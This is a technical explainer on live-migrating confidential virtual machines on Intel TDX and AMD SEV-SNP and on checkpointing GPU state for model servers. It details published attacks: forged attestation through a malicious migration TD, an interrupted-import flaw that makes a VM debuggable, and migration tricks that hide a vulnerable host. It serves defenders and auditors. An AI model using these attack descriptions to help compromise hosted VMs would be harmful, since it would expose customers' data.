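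If both sides accept, they exchange session keys. The TDX module on each host generates a 256-bit key for AES-GCM, which encrypts data and attaches an authentication tag. The migration TD on that host reads the key and sends it over the protected connection to the migration TD on the other host, which installs it to decrypt incoming data. From then on, the hypervisors can neither read the state they carry nor change it without detection.

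The keys work for only one session, so a host cannot import an image exported in an earlier session. Both hosts must be running during the migration, and Intel's 2025 specification excludes saving a VM's image for later use. However, Intel's June 2026 interface specification (Intel, 2026) applies the same data format to hibernation, which does store the image for later use. Anyone who relies on hibernation needs separate assurance that the stored image is the latest one.

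All of this depends on the migration TD. If it leaked the session keys, the host could read and rewrite everything in transit. If it gave the same keys to two destinations, both might accept the VM. Intel therefore counts the migration TD as part of the trusted computing base (TCB) of the VM it serves.

### Transferring the state and committing the move

The source exports the VM's immutable state before any memory. This state is the configuration the hypervisor fixed when it built the VM, such as its attributes and number of virtual processors. Some of these settings govern how the memory moves, so the destination's module needs them at the start. The module also checks the settings and refuses a VM that is not migratable or has debugging switched on.

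The source then sends the VM's memory while the VM keeps running. Its module packs the memory into bundles of up to 512 pages of 4 KB each. Each bundle has a header, and the authentication tag covers both the header and the pages. The header includes a counter that rises by one with each bundle in a stream, so the destination can detect missing or out-of-order bundles.

A hypervisor can run several streams in parallel to use more of the network, but then a counter for each stream is not enough, because an old copy of a page might be delayed in a slow stream while the new copy goes through a fast one. Intel divides the transfer into epochs and lets each page cross only once per epoch. The hypervisor has to open a new epoch to send a newer version of a page, and the destination processes the epochs in order, so an old copy cannot overwrite a newer one.

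The source's module also has to track which pages the VM changed after their export. In the established method, the hypervisor has the module block writes to a page before exporting it. If the VM tries to write to that page, the processor interrupts the VM and the hypervisor has to have the page unblocked. The module then requires the page to be exported again. These interruptions add overhead for frequently written pages, which pre-copy already handles badly. Intel's 2025 specification previews a method that uses the hardware's record of modified pages instead of blocking writes, but Intel had not released the method at that point.

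Each page is sent with its access permissions and its address in the VM's memory. The destination's hypervisor rebuilds the VM's page tables, which map those addresses to physical memory, and the TDX module checks the result against the exported information. Without this check, a host could change what the program does by swapping two genuine pages, even if it left their contents intact.

When little is left to send, the hypervisor has the source's module pause the VM. The blackout begins when the module stops all the VM's virtual processors, and it prevents them from running again unless the migration is aborted. The source then exports the state that changes as the VM runs, including the contents of the processor registers, along with the pages that must be exported again. The source cannot finish this phase while the destination has an outdated copy of any exported page.

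The source's module then produces a start token, a short authenticated message that permits the destination to take over. The token contains the total number of bundles exported since the session began. In the running example, again treating all 160 GB as ordinary memory, the four rounds of pre-copy send nearly 178 GB, or about 85,000 memory bundles. If the hypervisor dropped one from the middle of a stream, the counter would show a gap. If it dropped the last bundle of a stream, there would be no gap, but the destination's total would be one short of the number in the token, and its module would reject the token.

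The start token also determines which copy may run. The source's module issues it only after pausing the VM, and the destination cannot run its copy until it has accepted the token and its hypervisor has committed the import. If the migration fails before the token is issued, the source's hypervisor can abort it and resume the VM. After that, the source needs an abort token from the destination to resume the VM. This token shows that the destination will not run its copy, and the destination's module cannot issue it after the commit.

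The TDX modules enforce these rules even if both hypervisors are malicious, whereas Clark and colleagues' protocol works only if both hosts follow it. However, neither copy may run between the start token and the commit, so a connection failure in that interval lengthens the blackout. A host can also extend the blackout indefinitely by withholding the messages.

After the commit, pages that the source has not yet exported can follow by post-copy in any order, because the source's memory has stopped changing and each remaining page has only one version. If the hypervisor never delivers a page the VM needs, the VM stalls rather than continuing with wrong contents. The hypervisor may send a page twice, for instance through a slow queue and then an urgent one, and the module reports the copy that arrives second as stale.

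A confidential VM shares some unencrypted memory with the host for input and output. The hypervisor copies this memory by ordinary means, without protection from TDX. If the VM uses devices through TDX Connect, Intel's extension for attaching trusted devices, the host has to detach them before it pauses the VM. A VM that uses TDX Connect also has to move all its private memory before the start token, so it cannot use post-copy.

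After the migration succeeds, the source's hypervisor tears down the old VM, releases its key and reclaims the memory. If it doesn't, the old VM's encrypted data remains on the source, but the TDX module will not run that VM.

### Forged attestation in the 2024 review

Hania and colleagues from Microsoft and Intel examined an early version of this design over four months. They report that they considered 29 attack vectors and confirmed six vulnerabilities, four of them in live migration. They also made 15 recommendations for further hardening.

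The most instructive flaw allowed a host to forge attestation. A VM's measurements move with the rest of its protected state, so their integrity during the transfer depends on the migration TD. But the customer's only reason to trust the migration TD is its hash in the VM's report, and that hash was also part of the migrated state. A host could exploit this circular dependency by using its own VM and its own migration TD. The migration TD disclosed the session key, and the host used it to replace the VM's measurements with those of a customer's approved VM.

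After the import, a genuine processor would sign a report with false measurements, and the customer's verifier would have no reason to reject it. If the VM were the hospital's model server, the key service would send the model key to a program that the attacker wrote. Switching off migration did not prevent this, because the import function did not check that the incoming VM was migratable, and the attacker could make the forged VM look like one that could never have moved.

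Intel removed this circularity by no longer importing the helper's hash. The destination's module now records the helper that the host bound there before the import. If that helper is malicious, its hash appears in the report. If it is honest, it rejects a malicious helper on the source. Intel also made the import function check that the VM is migratable.

Two of the other migration flaws involved a feature for replacing a bound helper. The module recognised the replacement by an identifier instead of by its hash, and a host could forge the identifier the same way it could forge the measurements. The host could then attach its own helper to a VM that had already passed attestation and received its secrets. The VM's report also kept showing the old helper's hash after a replacement. Intel removed the feature. The fourth flaw, a set of missing checks on imported values, could corrupt the module's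 memory and had the highest severity score in the review, 7.9 out of 10.

The remaining two vulnerabilities were unrelated to migration, but one could have given a hostile hypervisor control of the TDX module.

### An interrupted import

Google and Intel did another review in the second and third quarters of 2025, which Google published in February 2026. It focused on version 1.5 of the TDX module, which introduced live migration and support for VMs nested inside a confidential VM. These features and their supporting code added 34,862 lines to the module. According to Swidowski and colleagues, 8,034 of those lines define metadata, processor configurations and the state tables that migration needs. All of the added code is part of the TCB of any confidential VM on the host.

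The team had the source code and, unlike in Google's earlier review, a machine that could run TDX. It did not examine the migration TD, which was not considered ready, or attacks that observe a VM's pattern of memory access. It also had no source code for the Intel firmware that checks the platform's configuration. The 2024 review had covered only the TDX module and its loaders, so neither review tested the code that enforces the migration policy.

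Swidowski and colleagues confirmed five vulnerabilities:

| Vulnerability | Severity | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-30513 | 7.9 | a migrating VM can become debuggable |
| CVE-2025-32007 | 4.4 | malformed migration data exposes up to 8 KB of the module's memory |
| CVE-2025-27572 | 4.1 | a guest can infer some of the module's memory |
| CVE-2025-32467 | 4.1 | a hypervisor can infer some of the module's memory |
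| CVE-2025-27940 | 4.1 | a hypervisor can infer some of the module's memory while binding a helper |

The last three exploit speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before confirming they are needed and leaves traces of the data it accessed. The team also listed 11 bugs and weaknesses that Intel does not class as vulnerabilities. One let an import skip metadata entries that should have been required.

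CVE-2025-30513 is a design error in how the module kept track of an import. Decrypting and installing a VM's immutable state takes a while, so the module does it in parts and lets the host interrupt and resume the work. The module checked each setting as it arrived, including that debugging was off, but did not record that an import was in progress until the last part was installed. Until then, it treated the VM as empty and allowed the ordinary procedure for setting up a new one. A hostile hypervisor could interrupt the import and use that procedure to change settings the module had already checked. The module did not check them again when the import resumed.

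With debugging on, the hypervisor has full access to the VM's private memory and processor state. It can also read the key for incoming migration data, so it can decrypt and alter the rest of the VM before importing it. Uncompromised migration TDs and a correct policy would not have prevented this, because the attack used a genuine host running Intel's latest release at the time. The researchers demonstrated the attack on real hardware.

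A later attestation report from that VM would show that debugging was on, but the host would already have the VM's contents. The host could also abort the migration and use stolen disk keys or credentials against the original VM. Swidowski and colleagues describe a variant that is even harder to notice. The host starts migrating the VM to itself, never completes the migration, and reads the VM's memory while the VM keeps working, so the hospital would see neither a move nor an interruption.

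Intel fixed the error by adding a state that the module enters at the start of an import. While in this state, the module blocks the ordinary setup procedure. Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the five vulnerabilities against its customers.

The module checked for the debugging setting in the right place but allowed the result to change afterward. The two reviews, a year and a half apart, each found a flaw in the import code with a score of 7.9, even though the earlier team had examined the same feature closely. More flaws may well remain. Customers who don't need live migration can avoid this particular vulnerability, which affects only VMs configured as migratable.

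### TCB recovery

A fix protects a customer only if the host has installed it, so the customer needs a way to check. When Intel repairs a component of the trusted computing base (TCB), it raises that component's security version number (SVN). If the problem is serious enough, Intel also carries out a TCB recovery, after which attestation shows that older versions are less secure. Relying parties can then decide whether to keep trusting a host that has not updated.

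Between September and December 2025, Intel distributed modules that fixed the vulnerabilities Google had reported. The fixes are in versions 1.5.24 or 1.5.25 and 2.0.14, depending on the platform. Public disclosure was due on 10 February 2026, and the recovery was to follow, so operators had some months to update before the details became public. During those months, a customer whose verifier waited for Intel's recovery could still have accepted a vulnerable host as up to date.

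An operator may not have to move or shut down its VMs to install a new module. Hania and colleagues describe an update procedure that pauses the confidential VMs on a host, replaces the module and then resumes the same VMs. Gao (2026) documented module updates for Linux in *x86/virt/tdx*, and the kernel's maintainers merged the text into a development branch in June 2026.

The migration policy also has to reject the old SVN. Otherwise, even if a customer insists on a repaired module when first approving a VM, the operator can later move that VM to an unpatched host. Swidowski and colleagues warn about this kind of misconfiguration. Raising the minimum SVN can be awkward for a VM that is already running. If the helper's measurement covers its policy, a stricter policy changes the helper's hash, which then no longer matches the hash of the helper that the host bound when it built the VM.

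This may be one reason the ability to replace a helper has returned. The June 2026 interface specification again includes a rebinding function, along with a separate approval function that only software inside a TD can call. The specification also defines a record containing the hashes of both the initial helper and the current one, which a verifier could use to detect the kind of substitution that was not visible in the old report.

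### What a customer should read in the report

Attestation shows the customer whether a VM can migrate at all and who would control the migration. These are the main items:

| Item | What to look for | Risk if the customer ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Migratable attribute | off, unless the customer has agreed to migration | the host can export a VM that should stay put |
| Debugging attribute | off | the hypervisor can read the VM's memory |
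| Hash of the bound helper | the value for an approved migration TD, or zero if there should be none | an unknown helper controls the session keys |
| SVNs of the processor and TDX module | at or above the floor for each | known vulnerabilities may be open |
| SVNs at the time the VM was built | at or above the floor that the customer set for the original host | tampering on the first host may have moved with the VM |

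Swidowski and colleagues advise customers to confirm that migration is off until operators have fully deployed the fix for CVE-2025-30513. Google Cloud excludes most of its confidential VMs from live migration, so customers would usually have reason to ask why a confidential VM there can be migrated.

The interface specification lets the host omit parts of the migration TD's identity from the hash, including the measurement of the TD's initial contents. A binding without that measurement would accept a migration TD with different code. The customer should therefore compute the expected hash with nothing omitted and reject any other value.

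Intel is also adding an optional Migration Setup Service. If the module supports it and a policy hash has been configured, then under Intel's specification the new record contains the policy hash instead of the migration TD's hash. A verifier that expects the migration TD's hash would reject this VM. The verifier therefore also needs a list of approved policies, and somebody has to examine what those policies allow.

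The SVNs from when the VM was built matter because current evidence describes only the current host. Suppose the operator builds the hospital's VM on a host whose module has a known flaw, then moves it the next day to a host with a repaired module. The new host's SVNs will be up to date, but if someone used the flaw to tamper with the VM on the first day, the migration will have copied the altered memory to the new host. The new record preserves the SVNs and processor model of the VM's original platform, so the customer can at least discover that the VM started on a vulnerable host.

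The initial and current values don't identify the hosts in between, so a VM that moved from Frankfurt to Dublin and back could have the same values as one that never left Frankfurt. Intel has reserved a field for the hash of an audit log, in which each entry would build on the one before, but the June 2026 specification sets the field to zero. An operator can keep its own list of migrations, but the customer has to trust the operator's word.

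The customer also has to decide when to ask for a report. The VM does not detect its own migration, so it does not trigger a new attestation afterwards. The operator can announce each move, or the customer can request evidence at regular intervals and before releasing anything sensitive. With hourly checks, the hospital might send patient data for almost an hour to a host it has not appraised. During that time, the hospital relies on the migration TD, which admitted the new host under the policy the hospital approved when the VM was built.

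## Moving an encrypted virtual machine on AMD SEV-SNP

As with Intel TDX, the hypervisor cannot move an AMD confidential VM by copying its encrypted memory, because the key stays on the source machine. AMD's solution has changed over three generations, and the current one relies on software that AMD has largely left unspecified.

AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), introduced in 2016, encrypts a VM's memory. SEV-ES, introduced a year later, also encrypts the processor registers whenever the VM stops running. Both were designed for a hypervisor that may have bugs but isn't malicious. SEV-SNP, introduced in 2020, was designed for one that may be malicious, and also prevents the hypervisor from altering a VM's memory or replacing it with an old copy.

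In SEV and SEV-ES, the VM's owner supplied a policy stating whether the VM could migrate and to what types of system. The secure processor, a small separate processor on AMD's chips that manages the keys, enforced this policy and authenticated its counterpart on the destination before the migration began. For SEV-SNP, AMD moved these tasks to a migration agent, an SEV-SNP VM that runs on the same host and can serve many VMs. Each VM can have only one agent. The agent typically doesn't migrate. The operator runs one on each host, and the source and destination agents authenticate each other and set up a protected connection.

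An agent can apply whatever rules its author writes, so operators have more freedom than before. But customers have to trust the agent's code, which AMD counts as part of the TCB of every VM the agent serves. Paradžik, Derek and Horvat (2024) point out in *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface* that AMD specifies neither how an agent should behave nor how it should send a VM's state across the network.

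### Launch, export and import

The agent and the secure processor's firmware divide the work as follows:

1. **Launch.** The firmware creates a guest context, a protected record of the VM's keys, policy and measurement. It hashes the VM's initial pages along with their addresses. If the owner has supplied a signed block with the expected measurement, the firmware refuses to launch a VM that doesn't match.
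2. **Association.** If the policy allows an agent, the firmware writes the agent's report ID into the context. This ID identifies one running instance of the agent. The agent then supplies a root key from which the VM can derive other keys.
3. **Export.** The hypervisor has the firmware swap the VM out, which means encrypting its pages and giving each an authentication tag. The agent requests the context, and the firmware releases it only if the agent's report ID matches the one in the context.
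4. **Transfer.** The agent sends the context to the agent on the destination. The encrypted pages can travel separately.
5. **Import.** The destination's agent passes the context to its own firmware, which replaces the old agent's report ID with the new one. The firmware checks and decrypts the pages, and the VM resumes under a new memory key.

The tags protect against outdated pages as well as altered ones. The firmware stores the tags in metadata pages, which it can encrypt and tag in the same way, and the context holds the root entry. This works much like the hash tree for the model's weights, because an old page has the wrong tag and the hypervisor cannot change the root. When Paradžik and colleagues removed this check from their model of the system, they found a rollback attack.

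A VM can request keys derived from the chip's own secret, but those keys change when the VM moves. Keys derived from the agent's root key stay the same, so the VM can still open data sealed with them on the destination. A dishonest agent could derive these keys too.

According to AMD, an agent can put a paused VM's state into long-term storage instead of forwarding the context immediately, and restore it later on the same machine or another. Intel's session keys prevent a host from importing an image from an earlier session, but on SEV-SNP the customer relies on the agent to import each context only once. An agent that fails to do this could resume last week's state or start two copies of the VM. Paradžik and colleagues also tested a version of their model in which an attacker could replay messages between agents. The replay caused the same key and counter to be reused, and the attacker could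 obtain the key that protects the VM's messages to the firmware.

### Copying memory while the VM runs

The secure processor is too slow to copy all of a VM's memory, according to *Secure Live Migration of Encrypted VMs*, an IBM Research presentation by Feldman-Fitzthum and Murik at KVM Forum, a conference for Linux hypervisor developers. The main processor is fast enough, but only software inside the VM's protection can read the pages. The developers' designs therefore run a helper inside that protection to read them.

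IBM's helper is a migration handler that runs in a mirror VM, which shares the original VM's memory and encryption key. The secure processor treats the two as the same VM. The hypervisor starts the mirror directly at the handler, which encrypts pages with a transport key shared by both hosts. The handler is part of the VM's boot firmware, so the launch measurement covers it. The owner checks that measurement on the source and destination before supplying the transport key. This design can move a VM whose operating system has hung.

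AMD proposed a secure VM service module, a small program that runs at the most privileged of the four levels within an SEV-SNP VM, where Omega also keeps its monitor. AMD's KVM Forum presentation *Confidential Guest Services with Secure VM Service Module on SEV-SNP* (2022) describes the migration procedure. The destination starts its own service module, and the source uses that module's attestation report to negotiate a transport key. The source's module then encrypts each page for the hypervisor to send and marks the page read-only to detect later writes, which require sending it again. Finally, the source terminates its copy of the VM and the destination starts running.

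A later AMD design combines the two by running the service module in a mirror VM. Gupta's *SNP Live Migration with guest-memfd & mirror VM* also describes an alternative that gives the original VM extra virtual processors for the migration work. This avoids creating a second VM, but the extra processors need identifiers that don't clash with the existing ones.

#### Tracking changed and missing pages

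Either the host or the helper has to record which pages change during the copying. Gupta assigns this to the host. *SNP Live Migration with guest-memfd and mirror VM* (Lendacky and Pankaj, 2024), the abstract for the same talk, assigns it to the mirror VM. If the host keeps the list, a hostile host could leave out a changed page, and the destination would then resume with an old version of that page that still has a valid tag from the helper.

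SEV-SNP is designed to ensure that a VM always reads back the last value written to memory, and migration has to preserve this property. Feldman-Fitzthum and Murik ask how to stop someone between the hosts from dropping or replaying pages, and how to ensure that the hypervisor sends every necessary page. Intel addresses this with ordered epochs and a total count in the start token. Gupta's 2024 list of remaining work for AMD includes integrity protection during migration and validation at the end.

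#### Restoring the processor's state

The hypervisor cannot write to a VM's encrypted registers. According to QEMU's documentation, an SEV-ES VM cannot reboot because a reset would require changing them. In a migration, the destination's helper is already running when the source's register values arrive, so it has to replace its own processor state with those values.

Feldman-Fitzthum and Murik propose copying the saved registers as ordinary memory and restoring them one at a time with a short piece of code called a trampoline. The trampoline must run from a page that both the helper and the VM can address, and each virtual processor needs its own. They describe this method as delicate but possible. SEV-SNP may offer a cleaner method, because software at the highest privilege level can turn a memory page into a save area from which a virtual processor can start.

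#### Support in Linux and the cloud

Linux stores a confidential VM's private memory through the guest_memfd interface. In 2024, that interface tied the memory to a single VM, so a mirror VM could not share it. Developers also still had to add support for post-copy migration. When Paradžik and colleagues completed the final version of their analysis in January 2025, no open-source hypervisor, including QEMU with KVM, fully supported live migration for SEV-SNP.

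AMD also does not appear to offer software for the migration agent publicly. In August 2026, its page of SEV specifications and downloads included firmware for each processor generation but no migration agent. AMD is still maintaining the other route, the service module, and revised its specification, *Secure VM Service Module for SEV-SNP Guests* (2026), in March.

Azure, AWS and Google Cloud all use SEV-SNP, but running such a VM is much easier than moving one. Oracle's *AMD Secure Encrypted Virtualization-Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP)* lists guest and hypervisor support in a recent version of its Linux kernel, but that doesn't establish whether live migration is supported. A provider that offers live migration for SEV-SNP probably relies on its own software, so customers should ask to see the code and measurement of the migration agent or helper.

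### The formal analysis of SEV-SNP

Paradžik and colleagues examined the design with Tamarin, a program that searches for sequences of steps that would violate a security property. If the search finishes without finding one, the property is proved for the model. Their model covers launch, attestation, key derivation, page swapping and live migration. The attacker controls the hypervisor and the network, and can issue commands in any order and compromise other VMs, but cannot break the cryptography.

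They defined 42 security properties and proved 37. All the secrecy and freshness properties hold, so for example, an attacker cannot learn a VM's keys without first compromising some other key or an agent. The proofs assume a secure channel between agents and at most two migrations per VM. They don't cover firmware updates or migrations that rely on help from inside the VM, such as the mirror-VM and service-module designs.

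The five failures have the same cause. A VM requests attestation reports and derived keys through encrypted messages to the firmware. The key for these messages moves with the VM, and nothing in a message identifies the host on which the VM sent it. A hypervisor can exploit this as follows:

1. The VM, running on host A, asks for an attestation report.
2. The hypervisor holds back the request and has the VM moved to host B.
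3. The hypervisor delivers the request to the firmware on host B, which accepts it.
4. Host B signs a report with its own chip ID and firmware versions.

The customer would conclude that the VM was on host B when it made the request, although it was on host A. Every signature is genuine, and the customer's nonce is fresh. Four of the failed properties concern misdirected requests and replies, for both reports and derived keys. The fifth concerns the resulting report. Paradžik and colleagues could still prove the weaker guarantee that a genuine VM on some host requested the report.

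The attacks were not tried on real hardware, since that would have required a hypervisor that supports migration, and the paper makes no claim about deployed systems.

#### Hiding a vulnerable host

Tying messages to a host would not stop an operator from running a VM on a vulnerable host and moving it to a patched one just before it requests a report. If the hospital's model server ran on AMD hardware, the operator could keep it on a host that had failed the firmware check, move it briefly to a suitable host whenever a report was due, and then move it back. Paradžik and colleagues call this a back-and-forth migration attack.

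AMD's protection against false version numbers doesn't prevent this attack. The firmware's signing key depends on a secret in the chip and the version numbers of the trusted components, so old firmware can't sign as if it were newer. But in this attack, newer firmware does sign the report.

The report's launch version field doesn't help either. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) defines it as the firmware version when the host created or imported the VM, so each import overwrites it. Intel's new migration record, by contrast, keeps the original host's version numbers.

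#### Proposed changes

Giving the VM a new message key after every move would prevent the misdirected messages. But the VM keeps a copy of the key in its memory, and Paradžik and colleagues did not see how the firmware could replace that copy without a restart.

To prevent the back-and-forth attack, they recommend that the migration agent check firmware versions. In their model, the attack disappears when both hosts must have the same version. In practice, an agent should allow moves to newer versions and refuse moves to older ones. This works only if the customer has verified that the agent enforces the rule. They also want AMD's specification to state the policy an agent must enforce, and to warn that the chip ID and firmware version in an attestation report may not describe the host where the VM was running when it requested the report.

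In the first version of the paper, from March 2024, Paradžik and colleagues promised slight design changes that would let third parties detect moves to vulnerable hosts. In the final version, they suggested that the report could list the platforms on which a VM may run. A customer could then reject a VM whose list included an unpatched host, without having to know which host the VM was using at any moment. Somebody trustworthy would have to compile the list.

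Paradžik and colleagues disclosed their findings to AMD but do not report a reply. AMD's change lists for the October 2024 and January 2025 revisions of its specification show no changes to migration. The October revision added a command that lets the host request a VM's attestation report. An operator could use it to document every move, but a dishonest operator could choose when to use it.

#### Why the destination's patches matter

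A vulnerable host could carry out either of two attacks from 2026. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues) manipulates a protected VM's stack pointer, which tells the processor where a program keeps its current working data. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde) makes the secure processor write values of the attacker's choice to memory. The second attack is especially worrying for migration because the secure processor performs the checks on every import.

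Zhang told The Hacker News (2026) that operators should install the available updates and consider temporarily turning off hyperthreading, which runs two threads on one processor core, for VMs that need especially high integrity. An SEV-SNP owner can forbid hyperthreading in the VM's policy, which moves with the VM and is enforced by the destination's firmware. Nobody can change the policy after launch, so an owner who later decides to forbid hyperthreading has to launch a new VM.

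### What happens to the vTPM

A vTPM holds a record of what the VM has loaded, the keys that sign that record, and sometimes keys that the VM needs to open its disk. AMD's 2022 presentation places the vTPM in the service module, out of reach of the VM's operating system, but leaves open how to preserve the vTPM's state. Migration makes that question urgent because the destination starts its own service module before the transfer, and a new vTPM there would have neither the VM's record nor its keys.

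The source therefore has to send the vTPM's state through a channel that the host can neither read nor alter. A host that could read the state could steal the signing key and forge any record. The state must also come from the same moment as the VM's memory. Suppose the model server loads an unapproved driver at noon. If the host could pair the server's current memory with the vTPM's state from 11 a.m., the signed record would omit the driver. The source should send the final vTPM state after pausing the VM, and the destination should reject any earlier version.

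Even after a perfect transfer, the vTPM's record covers only how the VM booted on the source and what it has loaded since. The VM doesn't boot again on the destination, so the move adds no measurements of the new host. The vTPM can therefore sign a fresh nonce and report all the expected values while the VM runs on an unpatched host.

The verifier therefore needs a new report from the destination's processor, and that report should include a hash of the vTPM's public key to show that the report and the vTPM belong together. The source also has to destroy its copy of the vTPM, or both hosts could sign records with the same key.

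### AMD and Intel compared

| | AMD SEV and SEV-ES | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces the migration policy | secure processor | migration agent, with some fixed rules enforced by the firmware | migration TD |
| What attestation reveals about migration | no report after launch | whether the policy allows an agent, the current agent's report ID, and the chip and firmware that signed the report | whether the VM can migrate, the helper's hash and the current SVNs; the new record adds the original host's SVNs |
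| What the customer must trust besides the processor | secure processor's firmware and a non-malicious hypervisor | secure processor's firmware, the migration agent and any helper inside the VM | TDX module and migration TD |

AMD's report ID doesn't identify the agent's code, whereas the helper's hash on Intel normally identifies the helper's code. The customer therefore also needs the agent's own attestation report, with a matching ID and an approved measurement. The agent doesn't move with the VM, so the ID changes on the new host. The customer can detect a move by comparing successive reports, unless the VM has returned to its original agent between them.

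A policy that forbids a migration agent may not rule out migration, because AMD's specification also lets a destination accept a VM without an agent when software inside the VM performs the migration. A customer who wants the VM to stay where it is should therefore check the measurement of any service module or migration handler as well as the policy.

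## Moving the state held in GPU memory

The Intel and AMD procedures move a VM's memory and processor registers. They would leave behind most of the example model server's state, because the 140 GB of weights, the KV cache and the results of whatever the GPU is computing are in GPU memory. When an operator assigns a whole GPU to a VM, the VM's own driver controls the GPU directly, and the hypervisor's page tracking doesn't cover the GPU's memory.

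The operating system inside the VM has little more information about the GPU's state. According to *GPU Checkpointing*, in the documentation for CRIU, an open-source tool for saving Linux programs, a GPU's memory, contexts and work queues lie outside a process's normal address space. *PARALLELGPUOS* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) explains that GPUs bypass the operating system and its paging for speed. Paging lets a system make a consistent copy of an ordinary program while the program runs, so pre-copy can't work on GPU memory without a substitute for paging.

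The usual way to avoid this problem is to stop the GPU and take a checkpoint, a saved copy of the program's state from which it can resume.

### Checkpointing through the driver

NVIDIA and AMD have both built checkpointing into their drivers. Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues (2025), in *CRIUgpu*, combine these driver functions with CRIU, so that one checkpoint holds both the CPU and the GPU state. On NVIDIA hardware, a move would go as follows:

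1. **Lock.** The driver blocks new calls from the program and waits for the GPU to finish the work it already has. If that takes longer than 10 seconds, CRIUgpu by default gives up and tries to return everything to its original state.
2. **Copy out.** CRIUgpu suspends the program's CPU threads. The driver copies the GPU's memory into host memory and releases the GPU.
3. **Save.** The program now has no direct tie to any GPU, so CRIU can save it like any other Linux program, with the GPU's contents as part of its memory.
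4. **Restore.** On the destination, CRIU recreates the program. The driver copies the saved contents into the new GPU at their original addresses and rebuilds the objects that the program used to control the old one.
5. **Unlock.** The driver accepts calls again, and the program continues.

Some serving programs, such as Ollama, restart GPU tasks that stop responding, which happens when a GPU is locked as well as when it is broken. Suspending the CPU threads prevents these programs from restarting tasks while the GPU is locked.

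AMD's driver interrupts the running kernels (the small programs that execute on the GPU) without waiting for them to finish, and saves their partial state along with the queues of waiting work.

The destination needs matching hardware. NVIDIA's *CUDA Checkpointing*, the reference for the driver functions, states that the new GPU must be the same chip type and have enough memory. If the operator supplies a list pairing old GPUs with new ones, it must include every GPU in the checkpoint. Stoyanov and colleagues add that a checkpoint from a server with four A100 GPUs will not restore on one with eight. On AMD hardware, the connections between the GPUs must also match.

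An operator could in principle run the first two steps inside a VM, detach the GPU, migrate the VM as usual and attach a matching GPU at the destination. But the model can't serve requests while its weights are out of the GPU, so pre-copy no longer shortens the blackout. In the example, the network transfer alone would again take about 12.8 seconds, and copying between GPU and host memory would add to that.

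### What CRIUgpu's tests measured

Stoyanov and colleagues tested CRIUgpu on training jobs, for language models of up to 8 billion parameters and on up to four GPUs in one server. They ran each test ten times and report averages. These are some of the results:

| Training job | GPUs | Size | Checkpoint | Restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | one H100 | 54 GB | 77.4 s | 38.8 s |
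| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | one A100 | 54 GB | 146.4 s | 98.9 s |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | one A100 | 9.9 GB | 12.8 s | 8.3 s |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | two A100s | 20.5 GB | 26.5 s | 17.2 s |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | four A100s | 41.0 GB | 55.1 s | 35.1 s |

The Llama sizes include only GPU memory, while the GPT-2 sizes include the whole checkpoint. Checkpointing and restoring the Llama job on the H100 took 116 seconds, compared with an idealised blackout of 13 milliseconds for pre-copy. Much of the difference is due to slow storage. The H100 server had a hard disk, and writing the checkpoint to it took 47 of the 77 seconds spent checkpointing.

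Faster storage would not solve the whole problem, because copying data between the GPU and host memory also takes time. In a test of that step alone, a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, occupying 58 GB of GPU memory, took 28 seconds to copy out and 11 seconds to copy back, or about 2 and 5 GB per second. At those rates, the example's 140 GB would take about 68 seconds to leave the GPUs and 27 to return. Adding GPUs may not help, since the time for GPT-2 rose almost in proportion to their number. However, each GPU in that test held a full copy of the model, so the amount of data rose too.

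Stoyanov and colleagues say that CRIUgpu has no steady-state overhead, so it doesn't slow a program down between checkpoints. This follows from the design, because CRIUgpu does nothing until somebody asks for a checkpoint. Their measurements cover how long checkpoints and restores take and how large the checkpoints are.

They also describe the restore as deterministic. CRIUgpu suspends all CPU and GPU work before it takes the checkpoint, so the CPU and GPU states come from the same moment. It then restores both completely before the program resumes, without re-executing earlier calls, which might turn out differently the second time. This doesn't guarantee that the program's later outputs will match those it would have produced on the source, though an auditor could easily read "deterministic" that way. The GPU can still add numbers in a different order from one run to the next and round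 them differently.

Determinism also doesn't rule out tampering. Stoyanov and colleagues had hardware failures and shared clusters in mind. In an ordinary VM, the host could alter the copied weights. To detect changes made in transit, the source would have to sign a hash of the finished checkpoint, and the destination would have to check the signature and the hash before restoring. Even then, the customer has to trust the software that made the checkpoint.

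### Recording and replaying driver calls

Before GPU drivers supported checkpointing, researchers implemented it by placing a layer of software between the program and the driver. The layer records the program's calls, and after a move it repeats the necessary ones to rebuild the GPU's state. According to Stoyanov and colleagues, the layer delays every call, often requires developers to recompile the program, and can leave the GPU in a slightly different state if the replayed operations aren't deterministic.

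Two newer systems keep the interception layer but reduce its overhead. One, developed by Huang and colleagues and now called PhoenixOS (PhOS), can take a checkpoint while the GPU keeps working. It predicts which blocks of memory each kernel will read or write, then validates the predictions. This substitutes for the missing page tracking. Huang and colleagues list live migration of GPU programs among its uses.

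*GPU Checkpoint/Restore Made Fast and Lightweight* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents GCR, which handles control state separately from bulk data. It runs a reduced version of the GPU's work on the CPU to find which data changed since the last checkpoint. GCR cut checkpoint time by 72.1% and restore time by 54.2% compared with NVIDIA's own tool, and by 63.6% and 87.1% compared with PhOS. GCR slowed normal execution by less than 1%. Saving only the changed data made checkpoints 86.6% smaller, which is promising for a model server, where the weights stay fixed and only the cache and working data change.

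*Foundry* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither PhOS nor GCR can restore CUDA graphs, because both systems rebuild the GPU's state by replaying calls. Programs that serve language models use these graphs to record long sequences of GPU operations, which the CPU can then launch in one step instead of one operation at a time. An operator could switch the graphs off, but the model would answer more slowly.

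A third approach runs the checkpointing code on the GPU itself. *Concordia* (2026) describes a small program that stays resident on the GPU, scans the parts of memory that a language model changes, and appends the changed pages to a log in memory outside the GPU. The program does this between kernels and between the exchanges that keep several GPUs in step. The log is meant for recovery after a failure, but pre-copy also needs a log of changed pages.

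All three systems complicate verification because they add software that can read or alter the model's state. *Concordia* inserts its own instructions into the kernels the serving program loads, so the GPU code that runs differs from the code the library's supplier published. A customer who relies on measurements would have to approve the checkpointing software as part of the trusted computing base.

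### Models spread over several GPUs

The example's server has to split the weights among several GPUs that constantly exchange partial results, so a checkpoint has to capture the state of all the GPUs at a consistent moment.

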